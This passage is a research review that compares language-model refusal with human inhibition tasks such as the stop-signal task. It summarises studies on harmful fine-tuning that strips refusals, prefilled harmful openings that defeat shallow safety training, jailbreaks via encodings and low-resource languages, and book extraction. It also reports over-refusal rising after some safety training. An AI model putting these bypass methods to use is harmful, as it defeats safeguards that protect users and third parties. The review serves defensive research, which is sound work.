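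Fine-tuning on 300 examples changed the model's weights, which could have disabled an active inhibitor, weakened refusal as a competing response, or linked harmful requests to knowledge that was previously unused. Any of these would make refusal less likely, so a drop in refusals doesn't show that an inhibitor had been holding the capability back. An old association can return quickly because it is well learned, whether or not anything was suppressing it. Stroop's students, for example, regained most of their lost reading speed after a single session.

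The speed of reversal would be more informative if it were compared with the number of examples needed to teach compliance to a model that has the same knowledge but no training to refuse. It would suggest that refusal had been suppressing a response the model already had only if the safety-trained model learned to comply much faster than the comparison model.

Tian and colleagues also read out the most probable word at successive layers of Llama-3.1-8B as it began to respond. In the later layers, words such as "cannot" appeared in the original model, and "Sure" and "Here" appeared after the harmful fine-tuning. At least from layer 16 onwards, no helpful opening in the original model became the most probable word and was then replaced by a refusal. This is weak evidence against target inhibition, in which the harmful answer becomes active before something suppresses it. The evidence is weak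 because the method would have missed a helpful opening that ranked second.

The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In three of them, probes on late layers ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time. But the direction that separated the two groups had turned by an average of 54 degrees across the five models, so the models kept the information but represented it differently. Tian and colleagues also report lower activity in 44% to 55% of the neurons they associated with safety, which is about the share expected if the changes were random.

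In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples displaced the refusal cone, the structure that controls refusal. As training went on, harmful requests activated the original cone less and less, and harmful answers became more common. Fine-tuning therefore altered this structure rather than merely bypassing it.

Harmful fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Tian and colleagues' five models refused an average of 4% of these requests before the fine-tuning and 59% afterwards, although they now complied with nearly every request for malicious code. If the fine-tuning had simply removed an inhibition, both kinds of refusal should have become rarer. General damage may explain part of the increase, since the models' scores on ordinary programming problems also fell, from 42% to 38%. But the models could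 clearly still refuse, and fine-tuning had changed which requests they refused.

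## The stop-signal task and the first words of a refusal

A language model can refuse from its first word, or it can start to comply and then stop. The go/no-go tests given to language models covered only the first case. Psychologists study the second with the stop-signal task, in which people try to cancel a response already under way. A simple mathematical model predicts how often they will fail to cancel it.

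### A race between going and stopping

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version of the task. An arrow appears on a screen, and the person presses the matching left or right key as quickly as possible. On about a quarter of trials a stop signal follows, such as a cross that replaces the arrow, and the person must withhold the press. The time between the arrow and the signal is the stop-signal delay. The software lengthens it after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, usually by 50 milliseconds, so that people fail about half the time.

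A successful stop produces no response, so researchers cannot time it directly. In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed a way round this problem, the independent race model. The arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts a "stop" process, and neither affects the speed of the other. If the go process finishes first, the response escapes. If the stop process finishes first, the person does not press. The time the stop process takes is the stop-signal reaction time. If it is constant, then

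P(escape) = P(go time < stop-signal delay + stop-signal reaction time).

Suppose that a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and that stopping takes 200 milliseconds.

| Stop-signal delay (ms) | Stop process finishes (ms after the arrow) | Responses that escape |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 400 | 16% |
| 300 | 500 | 50% |
| 400 | 600 | 84% |

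With a delay of 200 milliseconds, only responses with go times below 400 milliseconds escape. That cutoff is one standard deviation below the mean, and 16% of a normal distribution lies below it. Researchers can also use the share of responses that escape to estimate how long stopping takes. Half of this person's responses escape at a delay of 300 milliseconds, and the median go time is 500, so stopping must take 200.

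The model also predicts that escaped responses will be faster than ordinary ones, because a response escapes only if it finishes before the stop process does. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, the escaped presses in the example average about 420 milliseconds. Verbruggen and colleagues advise researchers not to estimate stopping time for anyone whose escaped responses are slower than their ordinary ones, since the two processes are then probably not independent.

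People occasionally press the key even when the signal appears together with the arrow, which should leave plenty of time to stop. Verbruggen and colleagues call these trigger failures, meaning that the stop process never started, rather than starting and losing the race. They are the human counterpart of the failures in the detector account of refusals.

### Shared capacity and deliberate waiting

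Going and stopping are not always independent. In Verbruggen and Logan (2015), *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, 192 people in four experiments saw several kinds of signal, only one of which meant they should stop and press a different key. For half of them, that signal stayed the same throughout, while for the others it changed every trial or every four trials.

Escaped responses were 43 milliseconds faster than ordinary ones when the valid signal stayed the same, as the race model predicts, but 7 milliseconds slower when it kept changing. Signals that people were supposed to ignore also slowed their responses, by 93 milliseconds in the group with the unchanging valid signal and 130 in the other group. Verbruggen and Logan conclude that deciding whether to stop draws on the same limited capacity as choosing the go response. A single, unchanging signal leaves little to decide,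 and they suggest that stopping may then work like a "prepared reflex". A model that must tell harmful requests from harmless ones faces a task closer to the harder one, in which the valid signal keeps changing.

Stopping also depends on how difficult the go task is. In Ma and Yu (2016), *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, 20 people judged the direction of moving dots and sometimes heard a beep that meant they should withhold their response. When the motion was hardest to see, their estimated stopping time was longer than when it was easiest, but they made fewer stopping errors because their go responses slowed even more. Ma and Yu explain this with a different model, in which a person repeatedly chooses between responding now and waiting a moment longer, using the latest evidence about both the dots and the beep.

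People also wait on purpose when they expect a stop signal. If the person in the example slowed to an average response time of 600 milliseconds, the escape rate at a delay of 300 milliseconds would fall from 50% to 16%, although stopping would still take 200 milliseconds. Fewer failures can therefore reflect caution as well as faster stopping. To discourage waiting, Verbruggen and colleagues recommend that researchers keep stop signals rare, vary the delay and tell people not to wait.

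Applied to language models, the race model predicts that a refusal becomes less likely the further a harmful answer has already got.

### Refusals after a harmful opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this systematically. They compared two early chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models from which their developers had trained them. To find where in an answer the safety-trained and base models differed, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

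D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) log[P(i)/Q(i)].

Here P(i) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token i, and Q(i) is the probability that the base model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and large when the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that the base model gives low probability.

Suppose only two first words are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a helpful answer. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats. If both models give the second word the same probabilities, the divergence at that position is zero, however much the models differed on the first word.

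Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and had the base model and the safety-trained model predict each token of the answer from the tokens before it. The models' predictions diverged much more on the first few tokens than on later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

They then fixed the first part of each harmful answer and let the safety-trained models continue. The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the fixed part grew longer. The race model also predicts a rise, but its escape rate approaches 100% as the delay grows. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate reached 42% with five tokens fixed and then levelled off, at 56% with 20 tokens and 57% with 40.

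The reverse experiment shows how much a refusal depends on its opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no opening supplied. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. With four other refusal openings, it fell to between 5.4% and 16.4%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the most effective opening lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

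The base models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues. Safety training could therefore make them look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. Qi and colleagues explain this by splitting the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h).

If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.0009. But if the first token appears anyway, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.9.

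These results are hard to reconcile with a process that restrains the harmful answer for as long as the conflict lasts, since such a process should still be detectable 20 tokens in. Competition between two openings explains them better, because whichever opening wins makes its own continuation likely and the competition need not continue. The opposing safety and continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found fit this explanation, since their outputs covered only the first 32 tokens.

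Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. In a second experiment, they used a training rule that limited changes to the model's predictions strongly for the first five tokens and only weakly for later ones. The rate of harmful answers then reached 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

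This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that protecting the first token left the rate of harmful answers at 72%. The results may differ because a first token such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a harmful answer, while five tokens can cover the whole opening of a refusal. However, the two teams also used different models and training data.

### Why training changes the opening most

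Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training has so little effect later in the answer. First, people who write training examples rarely write a refusal that follows the start of a harmful answer, because that would be an unnatural way to respond. Second, in training that rewards or penalises a model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

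Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason, which applies even when the model trains on complete refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each token in the training example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The training pressure on the token's logit is 1 − p, so it is 0.9 when p is 0.1 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. A base model may give "I cannot" a low probability as the start of an answer, so training pushes hard on those words. Once they are in place, the model can predict much of the remaining refusal, and training has little left to correct.

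The general argument starts from an assumption that Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. For any small number ε, there is a position t_c in the answer after which the base model is almost certain of each next token:

p(y_{t+1} | x, y_1 … y_t) > 1 − ε, for all t > t_c.

Here x is the request and y is the answer in the training data, which may be a refusal or a harmful answer. Let A_t be the table of derivatives that shows how a small change in each logit affects each token's probability. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits barely change the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that ‖A_t‖² < 2ε in this case, where ‖A_t‖ is the overall size of A_t.

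The model's weights, θ, affect the probabilities only through the logits, z. If a change in the weights can move the logits by at most a factor C, the chain rule gives

‖∇_θ p‖ ≤ ‖A_t‖ × ‖∇_θ z‖ < C√(2ε).

The limit is 0.14C when ε = 0.01 and 0.014C when ε = 0.0001. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights.

The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. When the rejected answer is harmful, training mainly makes its opening less likely, and the rest stays nearly as predictable as before. Lyu and colleagues show that one update changes predictions late in the answer so little that the argument also applies to the next update, as long as the steps are small enough for the number of updates.

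Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off well below 1. Lyu and colleagues argue that a probability around 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, which can usually continue in several equivalent ways. But with ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which holds whatever the probabilities are, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that level.

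An average of 0.5 could still come from many nearly certain tokens and a few uncertain ones, in which case training would mostly affect the uncertain ones. The argument therefore plausibly explains a tendency but doesn't prove that these models work this way. In this account, the later part of the harmful answer survives because safety training gave the model little reason to change it, and nothing needs to hold the answer back.

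### Tokens instead of milliseconds

The comparison with the stop-signal task is weak in several ways, one of which is timing. A person's go process keeps running while the person detects the stop signal. A language model has no process that runs between one token and the next, so a longer pause would not help it refuse.

The number of harmful tokens already in place is only a loose equivalent of the stop-signal delay, because the request is harmful before the model writes its first word. In the human task, this would be a delay of zero, at which only about 0.1% of responses would escape in the worked example. Qi and colleagues varied how much of the response was already complete, not when the signal arrived. A closer equivalent would be a task that becomes harmful partway through, such as summarising a document that turns out to contain stolen medical records.

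Unlike a person in the stop-signal task, who can no longer stop a key press after a certain point, a model can start to refuse at any token. Even a 1% chance of breaking off at each token would end 63% of answers within 100 tokens. But a late refusal may come after the model has given the harmful information, so counting eventual refusals would overstate how safe the model is.

The two processes also depend on each other in a language model. The same computation produces the probabilities of both the refusal and the harmful continuation, and because softmax probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of others. This is closer to Ma and Yu's account, in which a person repeatedly weighs responding against waiting, than to a race between separate processes.

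A person can stop by doing nothing, but a model has to produce words to refuse. If it refuses in the middle of a set of instructions, it has to write something like "I cannot help with this" where those words rarely appear in ordinary text. Verbruggen and Logan's task, in which people replaced one key press with another, is therefore a better parallel to refusal than the standard stop-signal task.

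Qi and colleagues' results have another possible explanation. A longer harmful opening might make refusal less likely because it strengthens the model's tendency to continue the answer, or because the text becomes less like the safety training data. Researchers could test these explanations by starting some answers with harmless text of the same length, such as a description of the weather. If refusals became equally rare, the opening's content would matter less than its unfamiliarity.

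### Training models to recover

If models fail to refuse partway through an answer because they were never trained to, such training should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often interrupting it mid-sentence. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with answers the model had given before this fine-tuning.

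The table shows the percentage of harmful completions when part of a harmful answer was already in place.

| Harmful tokens in place | Original model | After recovery training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The training also increased the divergence from the base model later in harmful answers, as expected from the gradient argument. The model assigns a low probability to a refusal in the middle of instructions, so training on one produces a large signal at a late position. General helpfulness fell only slightly. The original model won 51.8% of comparisons against an older model's answers, and the retrained version won 49.5%.

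Recovery training also helped when nobody supplied a harmful opening. A model sometimes picks an unusual first word by chance. Repeated sampling under varied settings produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests before the training and 11.3% after it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the model's refusals.

Psychologists treat stop-signal reaction time as a measure of a person's ability to stop. This model's success at stopping depended heavily on whether its training had included a few hundred examples of stopping. Those examples taught it a competing response, the refusal, at positions where a refusal had been improbable, so the result does not show that the model acquired an inhibitory process.

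Lyu and colleagues tested longer openings. They gave one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat recovery training in which the refusal always followed 50 harmful tokens, and fine-tuned another on plain refusals. The table again shows the percentage of harmful completions.

| Harmful tokens in place | Trained on plain refusals | After recovery training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 75.3 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 9.0 |
| 75 | 81.6 | 13.2 |
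| 100 | 84.3 | 20.9 |

Recovery training made failures much rarer, but they still increased with the length of the opening. Unfamiliar length alone cannot explain this increase, because the retrained model had practised only with 50-token openings yet failed less often at 25 tokens than at 50. This result supports the race model's prediction better than the original experiment did, because it separates the effect of how far the answer has progressed from the effect of how closely the test resembles the training.

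### Deciding before answering

Two methods from late 2026 instead have the model assess whether a request is harmful before it starts to answer. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. One version of the training rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation. Another uses a separate model to judge the reply and lets the trained model redirect the user to something safe.

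The test used conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several messages. Averaged over five benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies 59.9% of the time before training, 90.4% after training with the first kind of reward, and 92.9% after training with the second. Asking the model without this training to use the same format raised the rate only to 66.3% and 60.5%, so most of the gain came from the training.

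Ma and colleagues used KL divergence to measure the effect of training at each token. The effect was spread over the positions where the assessment usually appears, rather than peaking sharply at the first few tokens. It was highest around the usual position of the decision and faded afterwards. This is only indirect evidence that the effect peaks at the decision, because they took the measurements on replies by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision.

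A more direct test overwrote the decision with "refuse" or "comply". With "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely in all 104 test conversations, much as a refusal opening had made Qi and colleagues' base models look safe. With "comply", the untrained models became far less safe, while the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones. The training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision.

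The method did less to help models stop once a harmful reply had begun. When Ma and colleagues inserted the start of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse, a few tokens removed most of the safety of models trained without the method. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually. In Qwen3-8B, training made only a small difference, which disappeared with longer openings. The pattern Qi and colleagues found in 2024 thus also appears in newer small models, though this does not establish how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

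In terms of the human task, the model has learned something closer to waiting than to stopping faster. People who expect a stop signal delay their response, which gives them more time to notice the signal. The assessment similarly adds computation before the reply. This caution makes people slower, and in the Llama model it also increased over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% with the first kind of reward and to 21.6% with the second.

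Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They reward the model for identifying harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping its reasoning and answer consistent and free of harmful content, and giving useful advice when it refuses. The trained model diverged strongly from the original across many tokens on safety data, but only slightly on general questions.

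This shows that the training changed much more than the opening of the response, but part of the divergence may come from style. In a short first stage, the model learns to assess the request, identify and justify any concern, refuse, and suggest an alternative, so its reasoning would differ from the original model's even where the judgement was the same. A high divergence late in a response also doesn't show that a model could recover from a harmful start. Testing that requires starting the response with harmful text, as Qi and colleagues did.

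The training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average over eight safety scores from 44.0 to 92.8, but this version wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless requests, up from 4.7% before training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, wrongful refusals fell to 22.3%, while the average rate of safe responses on two tests with harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 96.0%.

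## Jailbreaks: strong habits or unfamiliar inputs

If a refusal works by holding back a habit, it should fail most often where pretraining made the habit strongest. A request for the next page of a famous novel would be hard to refuse, because the same text appeared many times in the pretraining data. The detector account predicts instead that refusals should fail on inputs that safety training hardly covered, such as a harmful request in Amharic.

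### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as two causes of jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still listed them as a prominent hypothesis and noted that researchers did not understand well why safeguards fail.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For some inputs, refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing words that rarely come next in pretraining text. This resembles the Stroop conflict, since the model has to refuse instead of giving a better-practised response. Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that many examples of compliance in the context weaken refusals, so practice within a conversation may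 matter too.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may understand a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding even though none of its refusal examples used one. It then answers as it would any other request, and this doesn't require a strong habit.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, on 32 harmful requests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. With two simple inputs based on competing objectives, GPT-4 answered 22% and 25%, and Claude answered none and 16%. With an encoded input, based on mismatched generalisation, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. With the most successful combinations of the two causes, GPT-4 answered 94% and Claude 84%.

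They also tested versions of the first two inputs that kept the form but removed the conflict. GPT-4's rate fell from 22% to 6% for the first and from 25% to zero for the second. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the drop, because the altered inputs looked about as unusual as the originals. However, the 22% and 25% represent only seven and eight requests.

These rates are out of date, but the comparison between models is still useful. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret most encoded requests, while GPT-4 could interpret many of them and answered some. A more capable model can therefore become less safe by gaining an ability that its safety training does not cover, even without memorised text interfering.

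### Why a stronger habit should matter

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not escape competing objectives, because the conflict is part of what training optimises. In a common form of post-training, developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. Suppose the algorithm maximises the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the earlier model, whose probabilities are π₀. The best possible result is a standard one:

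π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp[r(x, y)/β].

Dividing the probability of a refusal, R, by that of a harmful answer, H, and taking logarithms gives

log[π(R | x)/π(H | x)] = log[π₀(R | x)/π₀(H | x)] + [r(x, R) − r(x, H)]/β.

The log-probability margin after training is thus the margin before training plus a term that depends on the reward. Suppose that term is 6 nats for each of two requests, and the model can only refuse or give the harmful answer. If the harmful answer's log-probability was 4 nats higher than the refusal's before training on the first request, the final margin is 2 nats, and the model refuses 88% of the time. If it was 7 nats higher on the second, the final margin is −1, and the model refuses 27% of the time.

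Real training does not reach this optimum, and developers may reward some refusals more than others. Wang's redefinition tests found a much weaker effect of habit, about a tenth of a nat for each nat. The formula also contains no inhibitor, so evidence that frequent continuations defeat refusals would count against a pure detector account but would not favour inhibition over competition.

### Refusal rates across languages

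Translating a request changes how familiar it is but keeps its meaning roughly the same. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open-weight models on requests in English and in machine translations into 22 other languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

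The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in the seven with a share between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in the six below 0.1%. The table gives refusal rates for eleven of the languages.

| Language | Web share | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful | Gemma 2 9B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Harmless, average of the three |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | above 1% | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 0.9 |
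| Japanese | above 1% | 80.8 | 89.7 | 57.0 | 1.3 |
| Arabic | 0.1–1% | 82.5 | 93.5 | 79.7 | 1.9 |
| Korean | 0.1–1% | 77.3 | 88.3 | 50.5 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 0.1–1% | 66.3 | 92.7 | 67.0 | 2.0 |
| Swahili | below 0.1% | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 | 3.6 |
| Amharic | below 0.1% | 4.4 | 72.7 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Burmese | below 0.1% | 29.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | below 0.1% | 31.1 | 74.3 | 44.8 | 5.9 |
| Sinhala | below 0.1% | 41.4 | 67.0 | 40.9 | 7.4 |
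| Yoruba | below 0.1% | 43.5 | 66.6 | 20.8 | 26.7 |

In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a request that was harmful. A language model judged which answers were refusals. People checked 600 of its judgements on the six rarest languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. Most of the errors were answers wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be even lower.

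English had the highest refusal rate in all three models, but it should have had the lowest if refusals failed mainly where answering was most practised. The accounts based on habit strength could still be right, because they depend on how strong the habit of answering is relative to the habit of refusing. A model has had less practice at answering in Amharic, but probably also less practice at refusing.

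The models' activations give a better idea of what went wrong. Aziz and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the ten best-represented languages, using the same difference of averages as Arditi and colleagues. They then scored each request by how far its activations pointed in that direction. In most languages, a random harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one. But harmful requests scored lower in rare languages than in common ones.

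A model can carry this information and still fail to refuse harmful requests. Suppose, for example, that harmful requests score about 8 in English and 4 in Amharic, harmless ones score about 1 in both, and the model refuses anything above 5. A researcher could separate harmful from harmless Amharic requests with a cutoff of 2.5, but the model would answer nearly all of the harmful ones.

In the stop-signal task, this would be a trigger failure, caused by a tone too faint to start the stop process. That comparison fits better than a lost race because strengthening the signal helped. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to Qwen's activations, refusals in the rare languages recovered, although these languages needed a larger addition than common ones.

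They then built a classifier that decided when to add the direction and when to remove it, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests the classifier had flagged, but the model complied even with the direction added. A missed cue therefore explains Gemma's failures better than Qwen's.

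How well a model refuses depends on more than how rare the input is. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), seven open models complied with between 1.16% and 37.22% of harmful requests in languages with little training data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report of a multilingual testing exercise, found safeguards only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Differences in what developers include in safety training probably explain part of this variation.

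### Memorised books

Copyrighted books test the opposite extreme. Developers try to stop models from reciting them, and researchers know exactly which words to look for. Repeating a text in training strengthens the habit of reciting it, and *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this link between repetition and recall as the best-supported finding in research on memorisation.

Post-training reduces recitation even when it isn't designed to. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a passage and counted how often they reproduced most of what came next. The base model Llama 3.1 8B did so for 16.0% of book passages and 33.4% of web passages. Tülu 3 8B, the same model with general post-training, did so for 1.2% and 19.9%.

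Chen and colleagues then trained Tülu 3 to prefer the original wording when the system prompt allowed copying, and a paraphrase when it did not. After this training, the model could recall 27.5% of a set of well-known books and poems when copying was allowed, almost the same as the 28.0% before, and 10.5% when copying was forbidden. The weights were identical in both cases, so the instruction alone made the difference. This is good evidence that a memorised response can stay intact while the model gives another one. But the training worked by strengthening a competing response, the paraphrase, so competition explains the result at least as well as inhibition.

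In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a book's text Llama 3.1 405B reproduced at three stages of training. They used coverage, the percentage of the book's words that fall within a run of at least five words matching any of 100 outputs per excerpt. Coverage reached 92.0% in the base model. It was between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after further fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, none of which were test books.

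Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that coverage is not a valid measure of memory. Coverage counts runs as short as five words, which can match by chance, while researchers usually require about 37. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries that could give away some of the wording. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more.

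The summaries probably do not explain the whole result. Before the extra fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored only 7.36 with them, although the fine-tuning may also have taught models to follow a summary's wording more closely. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. In the most extreme case, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. Some memorised text had clearly survived post-training, even if the coverage figures exaggerate how much.

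Before the extra fine-tuning, GPT-4o mostly responded to a summary of a scene by writing its own version, rather than by refusing or reciting the original text. Writing a new version is a competing response. As with harmful answers, the return of the original text after fine-tuning does not show that an inhibitor had been suppressing it.

The models tended to recall more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers (the rank correlation between ratings and coverage was 0.70). This result concerns how much a model remembers once fine-tuning has weakened its restraint, so it doesn't show that the restraint fails more often for popular books. Ratings are also only a rough guide to the number of copies in the training data.

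The evidence from models with the restraint still in place is mixed. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that two of four commercial models continued copyrighted books on request while two at first refused, and that most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. In the multilingual testing exercise, safeguards against intellectual-property violations were the strongest of those tested. Safeguards can evidently be strong even when a continuation is well practised, but neither result shows whether they fail more often for texts with more copies in the training data.

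### More practice with toxic text

The closest thing to a controlled test of frequency gave a result that the simple inhibition account would not predict. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then gave each model the same prompts and rated the toxicity of its continuations from 0 to 100.

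Before post-training, training on more 4chan text strengthened the model's habit of producing toxic text, as expected. On prompts from ToxiGen, a set of benign and toxic statements about demographic groups, toxicity rose from 41.4 with no 4chan text to 49.5 when it made up 10% of the data. After post-training, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained with none.

| 4chan share of pretraining text | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after preference training |
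|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Li and colleagues attribute this to better recognition. Probes distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately in models that had seen more toxic text, which gives later training a clearer signal. Seeing toxic text more often may therefore have two opposite effects, strengthening the habit and making its cue easier to detect. In this experiment the second effect was stronger until toxic text reached a share of about 15%, after which the models' toxicity began to rise again.

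The models were small, and their post-training used general-purpose data and did not specifically teach refusal. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic text as a whole, so they could not compare a frequent toxic phrase with a rare one.

Other researchers have changed pretraining to make models safer, which Wei and colleagues had suggested as a way to resolve competing objectives. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining cut a base model's harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in another version. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models that had learned safety during pretraining kept nearly all of it after fine-tuning on school mathematics, unlike models that had learned it only during instruction tuning. These methods may weaken the harmful habit, but they also train the model to recognise harm, so the results don't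 show which change helped.

### A direct test of frequency

No study seems to have varied how often a harmful continuation appears in pretraining while holding the harmfulness of the request fixed. Researchers could do this without dangerous material by inventing a few thousand secrets of one kind, such as door codes for fictional offices, and writing each as a question with an answer of fixed length. They would then randomly choose how many times each secret appears in the pretraining text, from 1 to 128. Random assignment would make the requests equally harmful, on average, at every frequency.

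Several teams have already done the first half of this experiment, which is to vary how often a model sees a text. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describe models trained on book excerpts that appeared 1 to 128 times, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on sensitive text with six levels of repetition. The remaining half is to train the model to refuse questions about some of the secrets and then test it on questions about the rest. Asking half of the test questions in a form absent from the refusal training would also test the detector account.

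Before the safety fine-tuning, researchers would measure the strength of each continuation in the base model:

b_i = log p₀(H_i | x_i) − log p₀(R | x_i),

where x_i is the question, H_i the secret answer and R a standard refusal. Afterwards, they would record whether the model failed to refuse and fit a logistic regression:

log[P(failure_i)/(1 − P(failure_i))] = α + βb_i + γd_i + δu_i.

Here d_i is how strongly the model's activations mark the question as one to refuse, and u_i is how far the question is from the nearest refusal example. If strong habits override refusals, β should be positive. If failures come only from missed cues, β should be near zero, γ negative and δ positive. With a β of 0.1, a continuation 10 nats stronger would multiply the odds of failure by e, or about 2.7, raising a 5% failure rate to 12.5%.

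Researchers should count any attempt to answer as a failure, even if the code is wrong. A model cannot reveal a secret it has not learned, so counting only correct answers would make failures rise with the number of copies even if the model's willingness to answer did not change. Researchers should also analyse the log-probability margin, because most refusals may succeed and the margin would reveal effects too small to change the outcome. The formula for an ideal balance of reward and penalty predicts that each extra nat of b_i would reduce the refusal's margin by a full nat.

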